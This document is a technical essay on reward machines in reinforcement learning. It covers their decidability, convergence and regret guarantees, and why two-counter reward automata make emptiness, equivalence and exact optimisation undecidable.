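# Decidability and learning guarantees for reward specifications beyond finite automata

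## Finite reward machines and the guarantees they give

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) improves its behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards. Somebody has to specify what earns a reward. For a simple task, one line is enough, such as a point for standing on the goal square. Other tasks depend on history, such as bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it. A reward machine, introduced in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), is a finite automaton that tracks the relevant part of the agent's history and outputs a reward at each step. Because its memory is finite, people can analyse it automatically, and the standard learning algorithms keep their guarantees. Some tasks need more memory than any finite automaton has, and each enlargement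 of the memory puts some of those guarantees at risk.

### The environment, the machine and their product

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's actions, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. The undiscounted return is the plain sum of the rewards.

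The running example in this literature is an office drawn as a grid, which measures 9 cells by 12 in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019). The agent moves north, south, east or west. One task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on any decorations. Entering the office should earn a point if the agent has coffee and nothing otherwise, but the agent's position on the grid does not show whether it does. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a similar problem for a robot that should make coffee only on request. If the robot ignores past requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often requests come and how expensive coffee is.

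The reward machine supplies the missing memory. It does not read grid cells. A labelling function translates each step of the environment into an event, here "coffee", "office", "decoration" or nothing of interest, and the machine looks up the event in a table. The table gives the machine's next state and the reward:

| Machine state | coffee | office | decoration | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
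| u₀, no coffee yet | u₁, pays 0 | u₀, pays 0 | u₂, pays 0 | u₀, pays 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | u₁, pays 0 | u₃, pays 1 | u₂, pays 0 | u₁, pays 0 |
| u₂, broke something | u₂, pays 0 | u₂, pays 0 | u₂, pays 0 | u₂, pays 0 |
| u₃, delivered | u₃, pays 0 | u₃, pays 0 | u₃, pays 0 | u₃, pays 0 |

Few people will want to write such tables by hand for larger tasks. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to translate regular expressions and several temporal logics into reward machines automatically. A finite automaton can recognise everything these languages describe.

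The product MDP combines the environment and the machine, with a state (s, u) for every environment state s and machine state u. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if the machine's table lists u′ as the next state for that step, and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, and no longer on earlier history. A policy for the product earns the same expected discounted return in the original task.

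The drawback is that the product has |S| × |U| states, where U is the machine's set of states. The coffee task has 108 × 4 = 432, and a task that requires both coffee and mail, with a five-state machine, has 540. This growth is harmless as long as both S and U are finite. Most of the problems with richer machines start when U is infinite.

### Four questions, and the first two answers

Any reward specification raises four problems. Evaluation is computing the reward a given run earns. Analysis is determining what rewards the specification can give across all possible runs. Optimisation is finding the best policy when the environment's probabilities are known. The learning problem is whether an agent can find that policy from samples, without knowing the probabilities.

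Evaluating a finite machine takes one table lookup per step. Between steps, the program needs to store only the current machine state, which takes two bits for the coffee machine.

The most basic analysis question, the emptiness problem, is whether any sequence of events earns a reward. If none does, the specification is certainly a mistake. A graph search outward from u₀ for an edge that gives a reward answers the question. The shortest path to such an edge never visits a state twice, so a machine that can give a reward can do so within |U| events, and the coffee machine can do so in two.

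It is also decidable whether a simplified reward machine gives the same rewards as the original on every trace, and the argument of Xu and colleagues gives an explicit bound on the length of the traces to check. They turn a reward machine with n states into an ordinary accept-or-reject automaton with n + 1 states. The automaton reads pairs of an event and a reward, and accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the machine would have given those rewards for those events. By a textbook theorem, two finite automata that accept different sets of words differ on some word no longer than their total number of states minus one. So if two reward machines with n₁ and n₂ states are not equivalent, they give different rewards on some trace of at most n₁ + n₂ + 1 events. For the coffee machine and the coffee-and-mail machine that is 10 events, and a program can check all traces up to that length.

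Some disagreements between reward machines never matter because the environment cannot produce the traces that reveal them. For traces that can occur in a given MDP, Xu and colleagues prove that the shortest disagreement has length at most 2^|S| (n₁ + n₂ + 2) − 1. For the office grid, this bound has 34 digits. The exponential factor arises because their proof first converts the environment into a deterministic automaton. A direct search gives a much smaller bound. It runs both machines alongside the environment and looks for a reachable triple (s, u₁, u₂) from which one step makes their rewards differ. The grid and the two machines have only 108 × 4 × 5 = 2,160 triples, so the shortest disagreement, if there is one, takes at most 2,160 steps.

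Analysis can also say how much a machine can pay. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, treat the machine by itself as a little MDP in which the agent may pick whatever event it likes. They then solve

v(u) = max over events σ of [ r(u, σ) + γ v(u′) ],

where r(u, σ) is the table's reward and u′ its next state. With γ = 0.9 the coffee machine gets v(u₁) = 1 and v(u₀) = 0.9. No environment, however convenient its layout, can yield more than 0.9 from the start. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted these values for another purpose, to give the agent intermediate hints that speed up learning, but they answer the analysis question as well.

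### Computing the best policy

The product is an ordinary finite MDP, and the classical theory covers it entirely. Every discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and looks only at the current state, as Gaon and Brafman recall, and here "current state" means the pair (s, u). The optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation,

v(s, u) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′, u′) ],

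with the sum running over next states s′.

Optimisation can be split into two questions. The approximation question is how to compute the optimal value to within a given error. Value iteration does this by starting with v = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error starts at 10 or less, and 66 sweeps bring it below 0.01.

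The threshold question asks whether the optimal value exceeds a given number. An approximation may not settle this, since the true value could equal the threshold. With a finite reward machine, the product has finitely many deterministic policies, and the value of each one solves a system of linear equations. If the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are rational, the optimal value is too, and one can compare it with the threshold exactly. Linear programming finds this value in polynomial time, without going through every policy (the coffee task has 4⁴³²). An algorithm can therefore answer both the threshold question and the approximation question when the product is finite, but it may be able to answer only one of them when the product is infinite.

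### Learning it from samples

Suppose now that the agent does not know the probabilities. Tabular Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting optimally afterwards. The coffee task needs a table of 432 × 4 = 1,728 such numbers. After each step the agent moves one of them a little towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ].

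The number α is the step size. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values under three conditions:

- the table is finite;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each table entry, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. Without the first half, a bad initial estimate might be too far from the correct value for the updates to reach it. Without the second half, the randomness in the samples might never average out. Using α = 1/n at the n-th update of an entry satisfies both halves. A constant step size fails the second half, and in a random environment the estimates usually keep fluctuating around the correct values.

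The agent can also use the machine's table to look up what the machine would have done from each of its states, so one real step can update the estimates for all of them. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has found any coffee. Plain Q-learning records only that this earned nothing. With the extra updates, the agent also learns how to get to the office once it does have coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy, because every experience added this way has the correct transition probability. They also tested a method that learns a separate sub-policy for each move between machine states, which has no such guarantee. In the coffee task, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one makes the whole trip shorter.

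Convergence in the limit is a fairly weak guarantee because it doesn't bound how long learning takes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is stronger. It bounds the number of samples the agent needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the sizes of the environment and the specification, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves such a guarantee for discounted reward machines. The proof covers any objective that can be computed to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted rewards meet this condition because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 changes the return by less than 0.01. Another measure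 is regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy, which is harder to control when a counter has no upper limit.

All this assumes that the agent has the machine's table, but it may not. Xu and colleagues let the agent guess a machine, learn with it, and replace the guess with the smallest machine consistent with the evidence whenever an observed reward contradicts it. They prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if episodes are long enough to expose any wrong guess, and they take the sufficient length from their exponential bound on disagreements. Finding the smallest consistent machine is NP-hard, so in their experiments they used a faster heuristic without the guarantee. With it, the agent reached optimal policies on a driving task within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines still received almost no reward after as many as two million.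 Gaon and Brafman prove a similar convergence result with a different automaton-learning algorithm. Both proofs rely on the unknown machine being finite.

### What "undecidable" means

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose some algorithm H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers "stops" and stops if H answers "loops". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D and no such algorithm exists.

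Whether a reward specification can ever give a reward is undecidable in general once specifications have enough memory to simulate any program. For example, a specification could ignore the agent, execute one instruction of a program P at every step, and give a reward of 1 when P halts. Deciding whether it can ever give a reward would then require deciding whether P halts. Two counters provide enough memory for this simulation, so the question is undecidable for counting reward automata.

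Undecidability concerns a whole class of inputs, and individual cases can still be easy. Many programs obviously halt, and many specifications obviously give a reward. Even when emptiness is undecidable, a search through longer and longer traces will eventually find one that earns a reward, if one exists. But in general, no algorithm can compute when to stop searching. For a finite machine, the search can stop once it has checked all traces of up to |U| events.

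### What a finite machine cannot count

One reason to go beyond finite reward machines is that they cannot count events without a limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted in the original paper that these machines cannot count how often something has happened, but a finite machine can count up to any limit fixed in advance. A three-state machine, for example, can distinguish "never", "once" and "more than once".

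No finite reward machine can correctly reward the task "do A some number of times, then B once, then C equally often", such as loading N parcels, driving, and unloading N parcels. The machine should give a point exactly when the events so far are N A's, one B, and N C's, for every N ≥ 1. If a machine has k states, for any number k, its states after 1, 2, ..., k + 1 A's cannot all be different. It must therefore be in the same state after i A's as after j A's, for some i < j. If B and then i C's follow, the machine gives the same reward at the last C in both cases. But it should give a point only in the case with i A's, so it gets one of the two cases wrong.

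This is called a pumping argument because one can pump extra A's into the history without changing the state the machine ends in. The same argument applies to matching brackets and to any task in which the agent must later undo everything it has done. Adding states to the machine only moves the first error to a larger N.

### Some losses come from the horizon

Finite memory does not by itself guarantee that a specification can be learned. The discussion of learning so far has used the discounted return. Much of the work on formal specifications instead uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about infinite runs such as "eventually the agent reaches the goal" or "the agent never leaves the road", and asks for the policy most likely to make the statement true. A finite automaton can track either of these statements with two states, but neither has a PAC guarantee.

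Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps always suffices to tell whether a run satisfies it. For example, "the light is on for the first two steps" is PAC-learnable, but "the light is eventually on" and "the light is always on" are not. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that PAC learning is impossible for the two basic cases, reaching a goal and staying safe.

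In a small counterexample, an agent sits in a waiting state with two actions. At each attempt, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. The agent doesn't know which action is which and can only guess until it has seen one of the two exits, which may take a very long time if p is small. Yang and colleagues show that any successful learner needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. In their experiments with existing LTL algorithms, the number of samples needed for a reliably good policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, which is consistent with the theorem.

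In a discounted version of the same problem, with a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, the right action has value p / (1 − γ(1 − p)), which is just under 0.01 for p = 0.001. An agent that picks the wrong action forever therefore loses less than 0.01 and counts as nearly optimal by the discounted standard. The guarantee holds again, with the same environment and two-state memory, because the discounted objective gives very little weight to goals that take a thousand steps to reach. That may or may not be what the person who wrote the specification intended.

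If a richer machine is shown to be unlearnable over infinite runs, rather than under discounted returns, the extra memory may therefore not be the cause. Yang and colleagues point out that a PAC guarantee is still possible over infinite runs if the agent knows a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities, which rules out an arbitrarily small p. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an algorithm can learn optimal policies asymptotically without this knowledge. It translates every LTL objective into a finite reward machine whose long-run average reward the agent should maximise. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies a simpler method, plain Q-learning, for goal-reaching in a restricted class of environments.

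## Two counters make it undecidable whether a reward can ever be earned

Reward machines cannot count, so *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to them. A counting reward automaton has a finite set of control states, some of them terminal, and a fixed number k of counters. Each counter holds a non-negative whole number with no upper limit. At each event, the automaton finds a table entry using its control state, the event, and a zero test for each counter, which is a single bit showing whether the counter is at 0. The entry gives the next control state, a fixed whole number, possibly negative, to add to each counter, and a reward. An entry may also have the empty string in place of the event, which makes it a silent transition, a move the automaton makes without reading an event.

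The automaton never has access to a counter's value, only to whether it is 0. That is enough for the task "N A's, one B, then N C's", which no finite reward machine can reward correctly for every N. Bester and colleagues use one counter and two working states:

| Control state | Counter | Event | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | any | A | u₀ | +1 | 0 |
| u₀ | above 0 | B | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
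| u₁ | above 0 | C | u₁ | −1 | 0 |
| u₁ | 0 | any | end | 0 | 1 |

After three A's, a B and three C's, the counter is back at 0, and the next event, whatever it is, brings the reward. The reward comes one event late because the automaton tests the counter before changing it. The same four lines work for every N.

The control state and the counter values make up the automaton's configuration. A state of the product MDP is now an environment state paired with a configuration, so the product has infinitely many states. That alone would not make analysis impossible, but with two counters the automaton can run any computer program.

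### How two counters run a program

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, recall Marvin Minsky's 1967 result that a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite control and a head that reads and writes symbols, here 0s and 1s, on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Any program can be translated into one. A two-counter machine simulates a Turing machine by representing the tape as stacks, the stacks as numbers, and the numbers with two counters.

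Splitting the tape at the head gives two stacks, one for the cells on each side. A stack is a list that can be changed only at its top, which here is the cell nearest the head. Moving the head one cell takes the top bit off one stack and puts it on the other.

A stack of bits can be read as a binary number whose units digit is the top of the stack. Read from the top, the stack 1, 0, 1 is 1 + 0·2 + 1·4 = 5. Putting a bit b on top turns n into 2n + b, so putting a 0 on top of this stack gives 10. Taking the top bit off divides the number by 2, and the remainder is the bit removed.

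The automaton has no instruction for doubling, but it can double a number by moving it from one counter to the other. Suppose counter x holds n and counter y holds 0. The automaton takes one unit from x and adds two to y, repeating this until x is 0 and y holds 2n. To halve n, it takes units from x one at a time and adds one to y after every second unit. Its control state tracks whether it has taken an odd or even number of units, which gives the remainder when x reaches 0.

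This requires three counters, one for each stack and a spare for the moves. Packing their values a, b and c into a single number, 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, reduces the three counters to two. Adding 1 to b means multiplying the packed number by 3, and subtracting 1 means dividing it by 3. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the packed number is 12, and raising b to 2 makes it 36. To test whether c is 0, the automaton checks whether the packed number is divisible by 5. It can do all of this by moving units between x and y, as before. The automaton's first move can load the program's input by adding the right starting number to x.

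The simulation is very slow. Twenty cells on one side of the head can stand for a number as large as 1,048,575. The packed number then has more than 300,000 digits, and the automaton has to count through that number one unit at a time. Speed doesn't matter for decidability, as long as each simulated step of the program ends after finitely many moves.

### An environment with nothing to decide

Take an environment with one state and one action, so the agent has no choices to make. The action always leads back to the same state and produces the event "tick". For any program P with a fixed input, there is a two-counter automaton that simulates P, making one move at each tick. The automaton gives a reward of 0 while P runs, and if P halts, it gives a reward of 1 and stops.

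The undiscounted value of this MDP is 1 if P halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could compute the value to within 0.4 would therefore solve the halting problem, since its answer would be above 0.5 exactly when P halts. So without discounting, no algorithm can even roughly approximate the value in general.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the value is γᵀ if the reward comes after T ticks, and 0 if it never comes. An algorithm can approximate this value by running the automaton for n ticks, with n large enough that γⁿ is smaller than the permitted error, and answering 0 if no reward has come by then. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, 44 ticks are enough. But the value exceeds 0 exactly when P halts, so the threshold question remains undecidable. Other thresholds can be undecidable too. For example, if the automaton also gives a reward of 0.5 at the start, it is undecidable whether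 the value exceeds 0.5.

A planner can approximate the optimal value in any finite environment with known probabilities, as long as the automaton makes one move per event and γ is below 1. A counter that changes by at most 1 per event can take at most n + 1 values within n events. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, looking 66 steps ahead keeps the error below 0.01, and in that many steps two counters can take at most 67² = 4,489 combinations of values. The planner can work backwards from the last step through this finite set to find both the approximate value and a nearly optimal policy.

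An exactly optimal policy is harder to find. Suppose the agent chooses left or right at the start, and the automaton then runs a program P on P's own text. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it went left and P halts and prints 0, or if it went right and P halts and prints 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. If some algorithm could always name an optimal choice, one could write a program D that takes a program's text, runs the algorithm on that program's task, and prints 1 if the answer is "left" and 0 if it is "right". When D runs on its own text, it prints the number that rewards the opposite choice, so the algorithm is wrong about D. The argument also holds with discounting, because even a tiny reward makes one direction strictly better. Discounting only makes the loss from the wrong choice small when the reward is a long way off.

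### What nobody can check in advance

The same construction makes the emptiness problem undecidable for two-counter automata, since the automaton for P can give a reward if and only if P halts. The difficulty lies entirely in the specification, not in the environment.

A search for a reward in a finite machine can stop after |U| events, but no computable limit exists for machines with two counters. In the worst case, the length of the shortest rewarded trace therefore grows faster than any computable function of the size of the table. Finding no reward after a billion events is only weak evidence that there is none.

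Equivalence of two specifications is also undecidable. The automaton for P gives the same rewards on every trace as a one-state machine that always gives reward 0 exactly when P never halts. Someone who simplifies a two-counter specification can search for a trace on which the old and new versions differ, and will eventually find one if it exists. But if the versions agree, no general method is guaranteed to confirm it.

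Penalties raise the same problem. If we change the reward of 1 in the construction to −1, the question becomes whether the specification can ever impose its penalty. The person who wrote the specification can see the penalty in the table, but they can't work out in general whether the automaton ever reaches that control state with the right counters at 0. A penalty meant to deter some behaviour might be impossible to trigger, or one meant never to apply might do so after ten million events.

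It is also impossible to compute exactly how much reward an automaton could give in the most favorable environment. For finite machines, the same calculation required solving only a small system of equations. With discounting, the amount can still be approximated, but the approximation can't distinguish a specification that never gives a reward from one that gives its first reward very late.

### Silent transitions and the cost of scoring a run

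Even though it is undecidable whether a reward can ever be earned, computing the reward for a given run is easy if the automaton makes one move per event, as it has so far. Scoring a run of a million events takes a million table lookups, and if each event changes a counter by at most 1, each counter fits in 20 bits.

Silent transitions can make the reward uncomputable even for a run with one event. Suppose an automaton reads the event "go", then runs a two-counter program P entirely through silent transitions and gives a reward of 1 if P halts. No algorithm can compute this reward for every P, because doing so would decide whether P halts. A training program that used such an automaton might get stuck after the first step, and its operators might have no way to tell whether it would ever continue. Discounting doesn't help here, because no environment steps pass during the silent transitions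 and the reward keeps its full weight however long the computation takes. Even a rough approximation of the return would therefore solve the halting problem.

Silent transitions also need a rule for when the automaton makes them. Varricchione and colleagues, whose reward machines have a stack instead of counters, forbid transitions that read an event wherever a silent transition is available. Bester and colleagues define transitions of both kinds for every control state and zero test, but give no rule for choosing between them. This does not affect their algorithms, which make one transition per environment step and never use the silent ones.

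Removing silent transitions makes evaluation safe but reduces what the automaton can recognise. Patrick Fischer, Albert Meyer and Arnold Rosenberg studied such "real-time" counter machines in 1968. Their standard example of a task beyond these machines is the marked palindrome, which is a string of bits followed by a marker and the same bits in reverse. A robot that has to retrace its route through a maze faces this kind of task.

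The proof is by counting configurations. After m bits, the automaton must be in a different configuration for each of the 2ᵐ strings, because each string requires a different continuation. But an automaton with ten control states and two counters that change by at most 1 per event has at most 10 × 12² = 1,440 configurations after 11 events. There are 2,048 strings of 11 bits, so two of them must lead to the same configuration, and the automaton will treat their continuations alike. More states or counters only postpone the failure, since the number of configurations grows like a power of m while the number of strings doubles with every bit.

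An automaton that makes many transitions per event avoids this limit, but it may need a very large number of them. Varricchione and colleagues used counters for a maze task and stored the route as a number in base 4. Recording roughly the tenth move requires adding a number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. A single transition can add only a fixed amount, so the number of counter operations per step grew exponentially with the length of the route.

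Real-time counters are still useful for some tasks that a single stack cannot handle. For example, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that they can recognise n A's followed by n B's and then n C's. One counter goes up with the A's and down with the B's, while another goes up with the B's and down with the C's. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) proves that the conditions these machines check can be combined using "and", "or" and "not" by running the machines side by side. It also shows that one counter is enough to check whether a Boolean formula is well formed, but that no number of counters is enough to evaluate it in real time.

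With unlimited time, two counters can do whatever three or four can, but in real time each additional counter makes new tasks possible. Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg proved the real-time result, which *Counter Machines and Distributed Automata* (2018) summarises.

A machine too weak to check a palindrome can still have an undecidable emptiness problem, because the two problems allow different amounts of time. To recognise a palindrome, the automaton has to keep up with the input as it arrives. The emptiness problem covers traces of every length, and a long enough trace gives the automaton all the time it needs. In the one-state environment, each tick carries no information and only lets the simulation make another move. Given a program P, it is easy to check whether the automaton gives a reward after, say, 500 ticks, but whether it ever gives one is undecidable. Forbidding silent transitions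 therefore makes every run easy to score, but it does not make the specification easier to analyse.

### Which reward functions the automaton covers

Bester and colleagues' claim that their automata can model rewards expressible in "any formal language" is too broad. A formal language is any set of strings, and for some sets, such as the set of programs that never halt, no program can confirm every member. Elsewhere in the paper they claim only the recursively enumerable languages, those for which some program confirms every member but may run forever on other strings. Two counters are enough to recognize these languages if silent transitions are allowed, but then the automaton may run forever on a string that should earn nothing.

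Bester's (2024) master's thesis on the same formalism, *Counting Reward Automata*, narrows the claim to decidable languages, where some program always answers yes or no. This claim is more sensible because a suitable automaton then finishes scoring every run. Whoever writes a specification must still make sure that the automaton always finishes, and no algorithm can check this for every automaton with silent transitions.

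Two of the thesis's reasons for choosing counters are that they are Turing-complete and that the automaton can update once after each interaction with the environment. An automaton can't have both advantages, because reading arbitrary input with the full power of a Turing machine requires silent transitions, and updating once per interaction rules them out. The convergence theorem in both works is for the one-update version, in episodes of limited length. Even without a limit on length, that version cannot recognise marked palindromes, which an ordinary program can check in a single pass with a stack. Delaying the reward wouldn't help, because the automaton has already lost the information it needs by the time it reaches the marker.

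## Q-learning and regret bounds when a counter has no upper limit

The convergence theorem of Bester and colleagues covers only episodes with a maximum length. If no episode lasts longer than 100 steps and no step adds more than 1, the counter cannot exceed 100, so the Q-learning table is finite and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. But some tasks have no natural end, such as those of a warehouse robot that works around the clock, and nothing limits how high the robot's counter can go.

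### A counter that drifts away

Suppose the robot has two actions. Loading puts a parcel on a truck and raises the counter by 1. Unloading takes a parcel off, lowers the counter by 1 and earns a reward of 1. If the truck is empty, unloading has no effect and earns nothing. The best policy is to unload whenever the truck has a parcel and load when it is empty. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value with k parcels on the truck is about 10 − 5.26 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 4.74 for an empty truck and approaches 10 as k grows.

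The robot must first learn this by exploring. Suppose that at each step it loads a parcel with probability 0.6 and unloads one with probability 0.4. The counter then follows a random walk that rises by 0.2 per step on average, and after a million steps the truck holds about 200,000 parcels.

The robot sees any given counter value k above 0 five times on average, and after the last visit the counter stays above k forever. If the robot unloads at k, the upward drift is certain to bring the counter back to k later, but if it loads, the counter may never come back down. The probability x of ever dropping by one level satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6x², since the robot either unloads at once, with probability 0.4, or loads, with probability 0.6, and then has to drop two levels. The solution that applies here is x = 2/3. The chance of another visit to k is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, and the average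 number of visits is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

On average, the robot loads on three of these five visits and unloads on two. On each visit it unloads with probability 0.4 and leaves for good with probability 0.2, so at one counter value in three it never unloads. The table entry for unloading there keeps its initial guess forever, even though the true value is close to 10 when k is large. Where the robot does unload, it may do so too few times to correct the guess. With a constant step size of 0.1, the initial guess still makes up 81% of the weight in an entry after two updates.

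### Where the convergence proof fails

A standard proof that Q-learning converges works in rounds. At the start of a round, every entry is within some distance d of its true value. Each update moves an entry towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. On average, this target is within γd of the entry's true value, so after enough updates the entry is within slightly more than γd of it. Once this holds for every entry, the next round starts with the smaller distance, and over many rounds the distance shrinks to 0.

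The proof requires every entry to be updated infinitely often, because the step sizes for an entry with finitely many updates have a finite sum. The random walk violates this condition at every counter value. The proof also requires each round to end, which happens once every entry has had enough updates. A finite table always reaches that point if each entry eventually gets enough updates, but an infinite table may not, because there may be no last entry to finish.

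Restarting the task solves the problem of missing visits. Suppose that after every step the task ends with probability 0.1 and starts again with an empty truck. Each counter value then has a positive chance of coming up in an episode, and this chance is the same in every episode, so the robot visits every value infinitely often.

If every entry is visited infinitely often, they all converge to their true values, although the argument by rounds doesn't show this. An entry's long-run error is at most γ times the largest long-run error among the entries that can come next, and there are finitely many of these because the counter moves by at most 1. Applying this bound m times shows that the long-run error is at most γᵐ times a fixed number. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the long-run error must be 0.

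Restarts don't provide a rate that holds for the whole table. To reach a counter value of k, the robot needs an episode of at least k steps, which has a probability of at most 0.9ᵏ. It therefore takes more than 37,000 episodes on average to reach a value of 100 for the first time, and more than 1.4 billion to reach 200. After any number of episodes, infinitely many entries still have their initial guesses, so the largest error in the table has not shrunk. This may not matter much for an agent that always starts with an empty truck, because it rarely reaches those entries.

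The agent can also get the updates without restarts. As with finite machines, it can use the automaton's table to turn one real step into updates for other counter values. Bester and colleagues do this for every value up to the episode's limit. In a continuing task, the agent could update all values up to n at step n. Every entry would then get infinitely many updates, even while the real counter drifts away. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a million steps would require about 500 billion updates for each action if the agent tries both equally often.

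This count assumes that at each step the agent also replays its latest experience of the other action, so that it updates the entries for both actions.

### An optimal value function still exists

With discounting, optimal values always exist, though Q-learning may fail to find them. Bellman's equation keeps its form in the infinite product, with the automaton's configuration in place of the machine state. The right-hand side of the equation is a sum over next states, maximised over actions. It turns any guess v into a new guess Tv, and T is called the Bellman operator. If two guesses v and w differ by at most d everywhere, then for a fixed action the rewards cancel and the two sums differ by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1. Choosing the best action for each guess cannot widen this gap, so Tv and Tw also differ by at most γd, which makes T a contraction.

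This argument doesn't depend on the number of states. It requires bounded rewards, which a counting reward automaton always has because its rewards come from a finite table. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one bounded solution v*, and the iterates of T converge to it from any bounded initial guess. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one attains the maximum in each state of the product, and always choosing such an action is optimal.

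In the warehouse, v* differs for every number of parcels, so no finite table can hold it, but a short formula describes it. With two counters, the threshold question remains undecidable, but a planner can still approximate v* from a given start because discounting effectively caps the counters.

Without discounting, T no longer shrinks distances, and there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose a two-counter automaton adds 1 to its first counter for each A and gives no reward until after the first B. From then on, the agent's actions have no effect, and the automaton moves the units back and forth between the counters, giving reward 1 for each unit moved and 0 each time it switches direction. If the agent plays its first B after k A's, its long-run average reward is k/(k + 1). This average rises with k, but an agent that never plays B gets no reward, so no policy is optimal. With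 γ = 0.9, waiting longer also delays the rewards, and it is best to play B after three A's.

### Regret in a growing product

Regret is the usual measure of performance in continuing tasks without discounting. If g* is the best possible average reward per step, the regret after T steps is Tg* minus the reward the agent collected. The best-known bounds are from a 2010 paper by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer. These bounds depend on the diameter D, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart.

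*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) restates both bounds for regret over T steps in an MDP with |S| states, |A| actions and diameter D. Up to constant factors, any algorithm has regret of at least √(D|S||A|T) on some MDP, and Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm UCRL2 achieves the upper bound of D|S|√(|A|T log T). Both bounds require D to be finite.

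A product with a counter that can reach n has |S| × |U| × (n + 1) states, where U is the set of control states. Its diameter is at least n, because raising the counter from 0 to n takes at least n steps. The upper bound on regret is therefore at least n²√T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is vacuous once n is greater than the fourth root of T. For a million steps, that root is about 32, which the warehouse robot's counter passes after roughly 160 steps. With no limit on the counter, the diameter is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

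The lower bound on regret cannot be applied to a product MDP by substituting the product's number of states. Bourel and colleagues explain that the bound comes from specially constructed MDPs, none of which is the product of an environment and a reward machine. In a product, the environment's transition probabilities are the same in every machine state, which makes the agent's problem easier. So if the number of states grows in proportion to T, the substituted bound does too, but this does not show that no algorithm can learn the task.

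### Only the environment is unknown

This suggests a strong objection to the pessimistic bounds. Whoever wrote the specification knows exactly how the counter changes and can give the agent the automaton's table, so only the environment's transition probabilities are unknown. The agent could estimate these and compute everything else. In the office grid, it would have 432 cell-action pairs to learn about, however high the counter goes, so a larger memory would require more planning but no more samples.

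Experiments with finite machines support this. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) modifies R-Max, an algorithm that treats every state-action pair as highly rewarding until it has sampled that pair enough times. The modified version, QR-Max, shares what it learns about the environment across all machine states. On an office map, R-Max needed 272,080 steps on average to match the optimal policy, while QR-Max needed 24,222. A variant with access to the machine's table needed 3,125.

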